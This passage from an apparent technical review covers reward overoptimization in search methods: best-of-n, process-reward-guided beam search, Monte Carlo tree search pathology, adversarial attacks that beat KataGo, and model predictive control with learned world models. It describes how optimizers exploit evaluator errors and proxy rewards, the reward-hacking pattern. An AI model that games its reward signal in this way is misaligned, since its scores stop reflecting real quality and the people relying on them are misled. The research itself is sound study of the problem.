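The law also held when the tilted distribution replaced best-of-n, but this distribution was approximated by reweighting the same 8,192 answers, without training a policy. Reweighting limits the KL divergence to ln 8,192 ≈ 9 nats and cannot produce answers outside the pool. PPO has neither restriction, so the law still needs to be tested on it.

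### What a simulated true reward can show

With a gold model, researchers can score tens of thousands of answers per prompt against a fixed standard. If a proxy trained from that standard keeps giving higher scores while the gold reward falls, the proxy must be wrong about the standard. The result also doesn't depend on one company's models. Coste and colleagues reproduced it with the Pythia family of models, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for PPO with the OPT family.

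The gold model's scores don't show where it disagrees with people. In the riddle experiment, the best of 30,000 answers described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than the sponge. Most people would prefer the sponge, but the pothole counts as an improvement in the experiment.

Errors like this could bias the results in either direction. If the proxy and the gold model share a blind spot, answers that exploit it count as real gains, and the simulation understates the problem. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that reward models are too closely correlated for the results to transfer. The gold model may also be unreliable on the strange answers that heavy optimization produces, so some of the measured decline could be the gold model's own error.

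Raychev and colleagues' results show how a gold model can go wrong. Their gold model agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but in one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated point began with the same line. A second judge model also did not confirm their main finding, that judges which answer directly train better policies than judges which reason first. It preferred the direct judges' policies in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance.

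Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem. Among the code-generation failures that Gui and colleagues found, the reward model Eurus produced the clearest rise and fall. The share of correct programs peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by n = 32. With three other reward models, the share was already falling at n = 2, and the losses reached 7.6 to 17.1 points by n = 32. Such failures were rare, but n = 32 corresponds to a KL divergence of only 2.5 nats, and Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n up to 10 nats.

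## Beam search with step-by-step scores

Unlike best-of-n, which scores only finished plans, step-level beam search uses the evaluator's scores to guide the model while it is still writing. At each step, the planner keeps the best b of K partial solutions and extends each in K/b ways, until the b remaining solutions are complete. A final rule, such as the highest score or a vote, picks one of them. If K equals b, the planner never discards a partial solution and the method is the same as best-of-n, as Joo and Klabjan (2026) note in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*.

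### What changes when the evaluator scores unfinished work

Scoring partial solutions can help beam search find solutions that best-of-n would almost never draw. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. Best-of-n would need about a million draws to get one fully correct solution. A beam search with a reliable evaluator needs only a few candidates per step, because it keeps the correct steps and builds on them.

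He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this advantage in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*. Their planner ranks partial solutions by the base model's estimated probabilities and uses a reward model only at the end. The proof assumes that the correct partial solution is always more probable than any other of the same length, which is often false on problems where the base model needs help. They also construct a case where this assumption fails and a search that keeps one candidate discards the best path at least 75% of the time, however many samples it draws.

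Compounding can help a planner reach rare exploits as well as rare good plans. Best-of-n can raise a plan's probability at most n-fold. In beam search, the first round can raise it up to K-fold and each later round up to K/b-fold, so the limit for a solution of L steps is K · (K/b)^(L−1). A planner that draws eight candidates per step and keeps one could make a ten-step solution up to 8^10, or about a billion, times as likely, while generating only about as much text as best-of-8. A plan gets near this limit only if it scores well at every step, so an exploit that scores well only once it is complete benefits much less.

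Low scores for good work also matter more in beam search, because the planner never returns to a discarded branch. Suppose two of 64 candidates can still lead to the right answer, and their true values are higher than the others' by two standard deviations of the evaluator's error. If the errors are normal and independent, a planner that keeps only the top candidate loses both good ones about 40% of the time. A planner that keeps eight loses both only about 5% of the time. If every selection were this hard, though, it would still lose the answer in nearly 40% of searches with ten selections. Joo and Klabjan analyse a model of this kind, in which the errors are largest at early steps because the answer is still far away. They conclude that a wider beam reduces the risk, because more errors have to occur together, but does not remove it.

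### Good branches lost as the search grows

Yu and colleagues measured how often this happens with real evaluators. They trained Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B to write solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, and guided beam search with either an outcome value model (their name for a value function) or a process reward model that scores steps only for correctness. The baseline was repeated sampling, which generates independent solutions without an evaluator. They compared the methods on coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

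On both problem sets, with both models and both kinds of evaluator, search was ahead with one finished solution and behind with 32. With process reward models on GSM8K, it began more than 20 percentage points ahead and ended about 5 points behind. For DeepSeekMath on MATH, the differences in coverage between search and repeated sampling were as follows, in percentage points:

| MATH problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
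|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Leaving a level out of training increased the losses at 32 solutions by 6.5 and 8.9 points with the outcome value model. The increases were only 2.3 and 1.3 points with the process reward model, which was already performing very badly.

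The two methods finished the same number of solutions, but search wrote roughly eight times as much text because it generated eight candidate steps for every solution it kept. Its early lead therefore came partly from extra compute. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, report that with Mistral on GSM8K, one solution from search was correct for 75.4% of problems, compared with 52.9% for one ordinary sample. But when eight ordinary samples were drawn, which takes about as much text as that search, at least one was correct for 84.7% of problems, although a planner would still have to pick the right one. With 32 solutions, search fell behind despite using more compute, so it would be even further behind at equal compute.

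To explain the losses, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches in which outcome value models kept eight of 64 candidates at each step. In 77 to 89% of them, depending on the model and problem set, the planner had discarded every candidate that could lead to the right answer. In the rest, none of the candidates generated at some step could lead to it. Generating more candidates while still keeping eight did not help, and sometimes lowered coverage, even though the larger pools contained a valid candidate for more problems.

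Coverage doesn't require choosing a final answer, so these results show that the planner discarded good branches, not that it chose a false answer over a true one. Exploitation may still have contributed, since bad candidates can displace good ones when the evaluator scores the bad ones too high or the good ones too low.

Coverage is the right measure when a reliable verifier, such as a proof checker, can identify a correct solution afterwards. When an imperfect evaluator makes the final choice, repeated sampling may lose much of its lead because the evaluator will miss many correct solutions.

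### Does search help more on hard questions?

Snell and colleagues had earlier reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about difficulty. They ran searches on MATH with a PaLM 2 model and budgets of up to 256 candidates per step, and measured the accuracy of the final answer. They added up the scores of all solutions that ended in the same answer and returned the answer with the highest total. They sorted the questions into five equal groups by how often the base model solved them in 2,048 attempts.

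On the two easiest groups of questions, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. Beam search consistently did better than best-of-n on the next two groups, and no method made much progress on the hardest. Across all questions, beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets but often did worse at large ones. The proposed explanation is that the verifier is mostly right about easy questions, so further optimization mainly amplifies the verifier's remaining errors. On harder questions, the base model rarely finds the answer unaided, so the verifier's guidance helps more.

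The repetitive endings and one- or two-step solutions described earlier came from these searches. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) gives similar evidence of exploitation, showing search trees in which the planner selected steps with clear logical errors because a process reward model scored them highly. But Snell and colleagues did not check which branches their search had discarded, so pruning could explain part of the decline on easy questions.

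They also tested a version that wrote up to three further steps before scoring each candidate. It generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget, even though the extra steps should make the scores more accurate. They attribute the worse results to stronger exploitation. Another possible reason is that the extra steps used up to three quarters of the budget, which left fewer candidates to choose from.

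The two sets of results can both be right. Suppose 32 independent solutions include a correct one for 60% of hard problems, but the verifier picks a correct one for only 30% of the problems. If 32 solutions from beam search include a correct one for 40% of the same problems and the verifier picks a correct one for 35%, beam search is 20 points worse by coverage and 5 points better by final accuracy. The studies also define difficulty differently, since Yu and colleagues used the levels that come with MATH. With a single finished solution, when coverage and accuracy are the same, their search also helped most on problems of medium difficulty.

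### Stronger evaluators

The evaluator's quality matters more in beam search than in best-of-n because, as *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) points out, it affects which solutions get written as well as which one the planner returns. Snell and colleagues first tried a process reward model trained on human labels for GPT-4's solutions, but found that even best-of-n could easily exploit it on PaLM 2's solutions. They got better results by training on continuations from their own base model.

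Later evaluators are better, but search has not always benefited. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 23 sets of maths problems, with solutions by a Qwen model of the same size:

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 |
| Keep 1, extend in 6 ways | 71.6% | 56 |
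| Keep 1, extend in 20 ways | 71.2% | 187 |
| Keep 4, extend each in 6 ways | 71.8% | 202 |

Beam search with four survivors was statistically indistinguishable from best-of-8 in accuracy but generated about 2.5 times as much text. Keeping one survivor and trying six extensions took less compute than best-of-8 and was only about a point less accurate. With 20 extensions, compute more than tripled and accuracy did not improve. At least one of the eight ordinary samples was correct for 79.8% of problems, so a good evaluator could have picked better answers.

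The scores were less reliable earlier in a solution, where beam search depends on them most. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They were also less reliable on problem types that were absent from the evaluator's training data. A more extreme method, which always extended the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, achieved only 46.0% accuracy and reached a final answer about half the time.

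With a larger evaluator, search performed about as well as best-of-n. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a planner that kept the best of eight candidates at each step averaged 63.5% on seven benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model and 66.6% with a 72-billion-parameter one. Best-of-8 with a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model averaged 66.5% and generated a similar amount of text.

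Other experiments did find gains from wider search. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 5,975 questions from ten subjects and changed only the scorer. With a process reward model, keeping four partial solutions instead of one, and generating four extensions of each instead of one, raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. When the planner ranked partial solutions by perplexity, a measure of the model's own confidence, the same widening barely changed accuracy for one model and lowered it by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the others. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight models of up to 235 billion parameters and also found that accuracy stayed flat or fell when they widened beams ranked by model probability.

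Dalal and colleagues propose a formula for the largest useful number of candidates:

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

Δ is how much better a correct candidate is than an incorrect one, and σ is the standard deviation of the evaluator's error. If Δ is 2.33 times σ, the formula gives about 16 candidates. If Δ equals σ, it gives fewer than three. But the derivation assumes that exactly one candidate is correct however many the planner generates, so the share of correct candidates falls as the search widens. If that share stayed constant and the errors were independent and normal, extra candidates would keep improving the choice. Even with only one correct candidate, picking the highest score would beat picking at random. The losses with perplexity therefore suggest errors that depend on the candidate, such as higher scores for fluent but wrong steps. The experiment with the process reward model stopped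 at four survivors, so it does not show whether accuracy would eventually fall.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that search still helped at a budget of 256 solutions. They trained a value model on 2.5 million solutions, all completed by the small DeepSeek model they later used in the search. On four maths competitions, search with this value model averaged 45.7%, compared with 43.2% when its scores were used to weight a vote among independent solutions. With two existing process reward models, search gained only 0.4 points in the same comparison.

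This search also selected among candidates less often and less strictly than most. It scored blocks of 4,096 tokens instead of single steps, kept half of the candidates each time, and chose the final answer by a weighted vote, which worked much better than taking the highest-scoring answer. The search did not help in every case. With a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it scored 59.6% on the AIME 2025 competition, compared with 67.0% for a simple majority vote.

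The way an evaluator is trained can affect search results even when its size stays the same. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares several training methods in searches that kept four partial solutions and extended each in 4, 8 or 12 ways. An evaluator trained on automatically estimated step labels did much worse than one trained only on final outcomes, and its results varied more with the number of extensions. A method that combined both kinds of label did best overall. With 12 extensions and the larger of two evaluator sizes, it beat training on outcomes alone by 4.9 points.

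### Relying less on the scores

Yu and colleagues tried choosing the survivors at random, with weights that favour high scores, which turns beam search into something close to particle filtering. For DeepSeekMath on MATH, the planner kept at least one valid candidate 6.1 percentage points more often with a temperature of 10 than when it took the top eight. On level 5 problems left out of training, the improvement was 11.2 points. The scores are estimated probabilities, so at this temperature a candidate that scores 1 gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 0, and the planner chooses almost uniformly at random.

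A likely reason is that the top eight often resemble each other and share the same mistake, whereas a random eight are more varied. A selection counted as a success if it kept at least one valid candidate, so random selection could do well by this measure even if it kept fewer valid candidates in total. The test also covered only single selections, so it does not show that the planner would solve more problems in a complete search.

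In their follow-up work, Yu and colleagues trained a value model that estimates its own uncertainty. The planner draws a plausible value at random for each candidate and keeps the candidates with the highest draws, so an unfamiliar candidate with a mediocre average score sometimes survives. With 16 finished solutions on GSM8K, this method raised coverage from 85.8% to 90.5%, but repeated sampling achieved 90.8% without any evaluator. With one finished solution, the random draws lowered coverage from 75.4% to 67.8%. Adding a fixed bonus for uncertainty to every score did worse than the ordinary value model. They report that uncertainty estimates did not help on MATH, where the value models were less accurate.

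Joo and Klabjan have the planner keep partial solutions that score highly but differ from each other, because similar ones are likely to share the same scoring error. This improved on ordinary search by 17 to 35% on average without retraining the evaluator, and it beat the other methods they tested in 14 of 16 settings. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to account for the evaluator's uncertainty. In this paper's model, the total regret of standard search grows in proportion to the number of decisions, but it can grow more slowly when the search accounts for that uncertainty.

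These methods all try to avoid discarding the wrong branch. A planner could instead undo a bad choice later, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that sampling with backtracking can keep errors in step-level scores from compounding.

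## Monte Carlo tree search, and when more search makes decisions worse

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps every branch it has opened, unlike beam search, so it can return to one that looked bad at first. It became popular through computer Go, where the planner chooses one move at a time, but the same procedure can search over the steps of a written solution.

### How the algorithm works

The most widely used version is UCT, short for Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe it as a loop of three steps:

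1. Selection. The planner starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At each position it follows the move a with the highest value of Q(a) + c · √(ln N / n(a)). Q(a) is the average score from earlier rounds that went through a, n(a) is the number of those rounds, N is the number of rounds that reached the position, and c is a constant.
2. Evaluation. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the planner adds it and scores it, either with a value function or by playing the game out at random. If the game is over at that position, the planner uses the actual result.
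3. Backing up. The planner adds the new score R to the running average of every position on the path, Q ← (n · Q + R)/(n + 1).

The square root in the first step favours moves with few visits. Suppose one move has an average of 0.6 after 90 visits and another has 0.5 after 10. With c = 1, their totals are about 0.83 and 1.18, so the planner chooses the second move. With c = 0.1, they are about 0.62 and 0.57, so it chooses the first. In a two-player game, the planner assumes the opponent wants low scores, so the signs reverse at every other level.

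When the budget runs out, the planner plays the move with the highest average. Programs such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go and chess player, choose by number of visits instead. The rule for selecting moves during the search comes from a slot-machine problem in which the payout from every pull counts. Tolpin and Shimony (2014) point out in *Doing Better Than UCT* that only the final choice counts in a search, and they got better results by exploring more widely at the first move.

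### What happens to errors on the way up the tree

Suppose a planner scores 1,000 positions that are all worth zero, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. If it passes the highest score up the tree, the resulting estimate is about 3.2, an overestimate known as the optimizer's curse. Passing up the average instead gives an estimate close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.03.

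Maximizing at several levels in turn doesn't change this when the planner makes all the choices. With ten options at each of three levels, the result is the highest of the 1,000 scores. In a two-player game, the levels where the opponent moves take the minimum instead, which favours errors in the other direction. Taking a maximum of minimums of maximums over the same 1,000 positions typically gives about 1.1.

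Other rules fall between these or outside them. Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues (2020), in *Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, analyse backups that replace the average with a softened maximum. At a temperature of 1, two of their rules would treat the 1,000 worthless positions very differently:

| Backup rule | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.0 |
| Softened maximum with a uniform prior, ln of the average of exp(score) | 0.5 |
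| Maximum | 3.2 |
| Softened maximum without a prior, ln of the sum of exp(score) | 7.4 |

The last rule reports more than the maximum because it counts having many options as valuable in itself.

Plain averaging has the opposite fault. A position with one winning move and nine losing ones is a win for the player to move, but on a scale from 0 to 1 its moves average only 0.1. UCT deals with this by sending most of its visits to the moves with the highest averages, so that Q gradually approaches the value of the best move. But those averages include the evaluator's errors, so favoring the highest ones brings back part of the bias. If the planner weighted each of the 1,000 worthless positions by exp(score), the weighted average of their scores would be about 1.0.

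Further visits can remove this bias, because when the planner returns to an overrated position it scores the positions below it. The new scores pull the average back towards the truth if their errors are independent, but not if the evaluator makes the same mistake about all of them. Suppose a planner has ten moves, each with a true value of 0, and scores 100 positions under each with errors of standard deviation 1. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten averages is about 0.15. If a quarter of the error variance is common to all positions under the same move, it is about 0.78, and more visits would not bring it below 0.77.

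### Games in which looking further ahead hurts

Searching deeper can also make decisions worse when there is nothing to exploit. In the early 1980s, Don Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl studied minimax search, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead and assumes both sides choose moves by the scores of the positions it reaches. They found that deeper searches chose worse moves in a family of artificial board-splitting games. The effect became known as lookahead pathology.

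A small calculation shows how deeper search can increase errors. Suppose every position has two moves and 61.8% of positions are wins for the player to move, the proportion that stays constant from one level to the next. The evaluator mislabels 1% of positions at random. In a lost position, both moves lead to a win for the opponent, and an error about either one makes the position look won, so looking one move ahead nearly doubles the error rate. In a won position, a second winning move sometimes makes up for an error about the first, but not often enough to offset that increase. Overall, one move of lookahead raises the share of wrong labels from 1% to about 1.23%, and each further level raises it by about the same factor.

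This assumes that outcomes in different parts of the tree are unrelated, as in those early games. Nau and colleagues (2010) brought the competing explanations together. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary, they concluded that pathology is strongest when positions have many moves, when nearby positions have dissimilar values, and when the evaluator gives only a few distinct scores. Most real games don't show it, although Nau and colleagues found it in some chess subgames and in variants of the board game Kalah. Earlier models had shown that correlation between neighbouring positions was enough to eliminate pathology in minimax.

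Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether UCT, which averages evaluations, has the same problem. They invented "critical win-loss games", in which every position is a win for one of the two players. If the player to move is in a lost position, every move leads to a loss. If the player to move is winning, one randomly chosen move preserves the win, and each other move loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. At γ = 0 mistakes are impossible, and at γ = 1 every won position has only one correct move.

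With γ = 1 and two moves per position, the correct first move leads to a higher proportion of winning positions than the wrong one, but the difference halves with each level because later choices by both players weaken the effect of the first. The table shows the results when a planner scores every position down to a given level, with independent errors of standard deviation 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares the averages.

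| Levels searched below each first move | Positions scored per move | Difference in average true value | Chance of choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 92% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 95% |
| 5 | 63 | 0.095 | 86% |
| 10 | 2,047 | 0.005 | 63% |
| 15 | 65,535 | 0.0002 | 54% |

The planner started with good information and then diluted it. This differs from exploitation because the scores are unbiased and the planner ends up choosing almost at random between the two moves, whereas an exploited planner would prefer the wrong one.

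Nguyen and Ramanujan's theorem concerns this kind of exhaustive search. It states that when γ = 1, UCT with a budget of N positions shows lookahead pathology, even with a perfect evaluator, if

c ≥ √(N³/(2 ln N))

A constant this large makes the visit bonus outweigh any difference in scores, so UCT fills the tree level by level. For a budget of 100 positions, c would have to be at least 330, and for 10,000 positions about 233,000, far above the standard √2 for scores between 0 and 1. The proof also relies on the difference between the moves shrinking towards zero, but the difference never reaches zero. With a perfect evaluator, the correct move still has a slightly higher average whenever the search completes a level. While the bottom level is only partly filled, it can easily hide so small an advantage.

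The experiments cover more realistic settings. To get plausible errors, Nguyen and Ramanujan collected about 100,000 chess positions with each of two sampling methods and used deep searches by the chess engine Stockfish to label them as won or lost. They then recorded the scores that Stockfish gave without looking ahead. For each position in an artificial game, the evaluator's score was a random draw from the recorded scores for won or lost positions. They ran UCT on 500 games per setting with budgets from 10 to 100,000 rounds:

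- At γ = 1, more search led to worse choices for every exploration constant, number of moves and evaluator they tried.
- At γ = 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per position and a large c.
- At γ = 0.5, it almost never happened.

Minimax search was similarly vulnerable, particularly at γ of 0.7 or more. The scores were finely graded, so the pathology does not require coarse scoring. UCT showed little pathology in the original games from the 1980s, but these games had to be small enough to fit in memory.

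It is still unknown whether UCT behaves this way in any real game. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that 40 to 50% of the chess positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9, yet chess programs play better when they search deeper. One difference is that Nguyen and Ramanujan's games keep γ constant, while chess mixes sharp positions with forgiving ones. Another is that a score in their games depends only on whether the position is won, not on how close or secure the win is.

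### How search moves away from the prior

AlphaZero and its successors add a policy network, which gives each move a prior probability p(a) before the search begins. It has the role of the base distribution here. The selection rule becomes

Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N/(1 + n(a))

This rule is a handcrafted heuristic, loosely based on earlier work on the slot-machine problem but with a prior added. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a familiar problem. As the search proceeds, the share of visits that each move receives tracks the distribution q that maximizes

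Σ q(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(p‖q), with λ = c · √N/(A + N)

where A is the number of available moves. The solution is

q(a) = λ · p(a)/(α − Q(a))

with α set so that the shares add up to 1. For large N, the penalty weight λ is about c/√N, so 100 times as many simulations make it 10 times weaker. Selection pressure therefore rises with the search budget even if nobody changes a setting. In the limit, all the visits go to the move with the highest Q. Grill and colleagues derive a similar result for UCT, with a different measure of distance and a penalty that also shrinks roughly as 1/√N.

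Suppose one move has a prior of 1% and a Q of 1, and all the others have a Q of 0.5. The first move gets 10% of visits when λ = 0.5, 80% when λ = 0.1 and 98% when λ = 0.01. With c = 1, the last two values of λ correspond to roughly 100 and 10,000 simulations.

The KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one used to measure selection pressure earlier. KL(p‖q) is infinite if q gives no probability to a move with nonzero prior probability, so the search never abandons a move completely. In this example, at λ = 0.01, a move that scores 0.5 below the leader still gets about 2% of the visits, whereas a tilted distribution with the same temperature would give it practically none. These visits provide some protection against mistaken pruning, because a good move with a bad early score can recover. *Twice-Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) notes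 that some recent versions of MCTS do output the tilted distribution.

The prior in MCTS protects less against exploits than the base distribution does in best-of-n. Best-of-n can make a plan at most n times as likely as it was under the base distribution. In MCTS, a low prior mainly delays a move's first visit, which happens only when c · p(a) · √N makes up for the move's lower starting estimate. If that estimate is 0.1 below the leader's Q, c is 1 and the prior is one in 10,000, the first visit takes about a million simulations. But once the search has tried the move and λ has fallen well below the move's lead in Q, the move gets most of the visits, however small its prior was.

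Grill and colleagues also built a version of AlphaZero that uses the exact solution instead of visit counts. It did better than the original on Atari games and continuous control tasks, most clearly when the search was short.

All these formulas use Q, the average that the search computes for a move, rather than the evaluator's first score for it. More simulations push the planner harder towards moves with a high Q, but they can also lower the Q of a move that looked good at first. The outcome depends on whether the search can correct the error in the first score by evaluating deeper positions.

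### When search corrects the evaluator

In board games, deeper search usually leads to better decisions. Nguyen and Ramanujan name faster hardware, which allowed deeper minimax searches, as a key reason IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) estimates the strength of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about 91% of games. Without search, KataGo's network was rated about 2,740, the level of a weak professional. With 512 simulations per move, it was rated about 4,500, above the best human player's 3,845. For all the KataGo networks compared in the paper, strength rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of search.

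Search can correct an evaluator in Go because it adds information that the evaluator lacks. The program simulates moves with the exact rules, so it always predicts the resulting board correctly. If a move scores well only because the evaluator failed to account for a reply, the search may find that reply and lower the move's average. Some lines reach the end of the game, where the actual result replaces the estimate. A planner writing a maths solution gets less new information from search, because reaching a final answer doesn't reveal whether the answer is right. Unless the planner has a reliable checker, its deepest scores still come from the same evaluator.

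The ratings are limited as evidence about exploitation because they come from games between KataGo networks. If all the networks misjudge the same kind of position, neither player can take advantage of the error, and the ratings will not reflect it.

### Attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for such positions by training an attacker program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It learned to beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs.

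Their first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but a small amount of search stopped it. Even an attacker that accurately simulated KataGo's search won 88% of games when KataGo used eight visits (search simulations) per move, but only 8% at 16 visits. No version of the attack could exploit KataGo at 32 or more visits.

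The second attack led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often dropped only one move before the capture. The attack won every game against KataGo without search, 97% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at 10 million. The last figure comes from only 50 games because a single move with 10 million visits takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

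More search helped KataGo, but slowly. Wang and colleagues took ten games that it had lost using 1,600 visits per move, and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 5,000 visits it found a winning move in two of the ten positions, with 50,000 in five, and with 500,000 in eight. In five other positions, from games KataGo had lost using a million visits per move, it did not find the right move even with a billion visits.

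The attacker had adapted to its opponent. In games against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the deciding mistake. A later attacker, trained against deeper searches, beat KataGo at 10 million visits with traps that took an average of 8.4 moves. These traps exploit the shared error described earlier. The ring lasts for many moves, so the evaluator misjudges nearly every position after the mistake, and averaging more of them doesn't help. The search has to follow a line all the way to the capture, which gets harder with each extra move in the trap.

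KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against the improved versions. They also trained a defended version of their own over nine rounds, training attacker and defender in turn. The table gives the attackers' win rates, with the undefended version for comparison.

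| Version of KataGo | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | 10 million visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | 97% | not reported | 72% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% | not reported |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% | not reported |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | not reported |

Each row uses a different attacker, so the rows cannot be compared to find the safest version. Within each row, more search reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. Other attacks weakened much faster as search increased. One attacker won 81% of games against the version with nine rounds of training at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

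Tseng and colleagues propose judging such declines against the benefit of search in ordinary games. They had each program play a copy of itself whose search budget was fixed, and measured how quickly the program's win rate rose as its own budget grew. Against the strongest attackers, every defended version improved much more slowly than this. A rough calculation suggests the same for the undefended version. Going from 4,096 to 10 million visits raised its win rate against the ring attack from about 3% to 28%, a gain of around 460 Elo points. Wang and colleagues' estimates for an older KataGo network imply a gain of about 150 points per doubling of search, or nearly 1,700 points over the same range if the trend held that far.

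The true benefit of more search against the ring attack may be even smaller. To save computation, the attacker assumed that KataGo would play without search, which became less accurate as KataGo searched more. Wang and colleagues examined five games in which the attacker had a winning position against KataGo at a million visits and then lost the advantage. When the attacker simulated some of KataGo's search, it found the correct move in all five, although one game required simulating 100,000 visits.

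These win rates measure the worst case, in which an opponent trained for the purpose, rather than KataGo's own search, steered the game towards rings. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Such positions are very rare in ordinary play, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited them since KataGo's release in 2019.

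## Planning actions with a learned world model

KataGo could search deeply because it had the exact rules of Go. A robot has no such rules for how its body and surroundings will respond, so many planners in robotics learn a world model from data and then search through its predictions, which may be wrong.

### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) repeats four steps:

1. Propose sequences of the next H actions.
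2. Use the world model to predict the states and rewards that each sequence would produce.
3. Add up the rewards, plus a learned estimate of what the final state is worth.
4. Execute the first action of the best sequence, observe the result and plan again.

The score of a sequence is

G = Σ γ^h · r(z_h, a_h) + γ^H · V(z_H), with z_(h+1) = d(z_h, a_h)

The sum runs from h = 0 to H − 1. z_h is the predicted state, a_h the action, d the learned dynamics, r the learned reward, V the value function and γ a discount factor slightly below 1. The planner scores each sequence separately, so it does not back up values through a tree.

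Any of the three learned parts can have errors. The dynamics model may let a hand pass through a table, the reward model may give a stumble the reward for a step, and the value function may overrate a pose from which the robot will fall. Replanning after every action limits the effect of dynamics errors because each new plan starts from the real state, but errors in the reward model and value function affect every new plan.

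The value function V matters most when plans are short. TD-MPC2, a widely used MPC system, plans three steps ahead. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and no reward exceeds 1, the three discounted predicted rewards add up to at most 2.97, while V can contribute up to 97.

### Three ways to search for a sequence

Random shooting draws n action sequences from a fixed distribution and picks the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n applied to actions, so it can make any sequence at most n times as likely as it was under that distribution.

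Iterative resampling updates the sampling distribution after each round. In a typical version of the cross-entropy method (CEM), the planner draws 300 action sequences, fits a normal distribution to the best 30, and draws the next 300 from that distribution, continuing for 30 rounds. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which TD-MPC2 uses, is similar but gives better sequences more weight.

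Selection pressure compounds over CEM's rounds. Suppose a plan consists of 50 independent standard normal numbers, and its score is their sum. Random shooting with 9,000 plans finds a best plan that scores about 3.8 standard deviations above average. If CEM spreads 9,000 samples over 30 rounds, its average plan ends up about 47 standard deviations above the starting average, ignoring sampling noise. The KL divergence of CEM's final distribution from the starting distribution is about 1,100 nats, compared with 8 for random shooting. If the score stops tracking true value at 10 standard deviations above average, random shooting will practically never reach that point, but CEM will pass it in its sixth round. Limits on the size of actions prevent real planners from going this far.

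Because the world model is a neural network, a planner using gradient ascent can calculate how the score changes with every number in the plan and adjust them all at once. A three-step plan for a humanoid robot with 61 action dimensions contains 183 numbers. Suppose that changing any of them by 0.01 raises or lowers the score by 0.01, depending on the direction. Random changes of this size typically move the score by about 0.14, but following the gradient raises it by 1.83. Resampling can follow trends broad enough to show up among its samples, while gradient ascent can also follow features much narrower than the gaps between samples. Gradient ascent can still miss exploits that broad sampling would find, because it gets stuck at local peaks.

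### Plans that work only in the model

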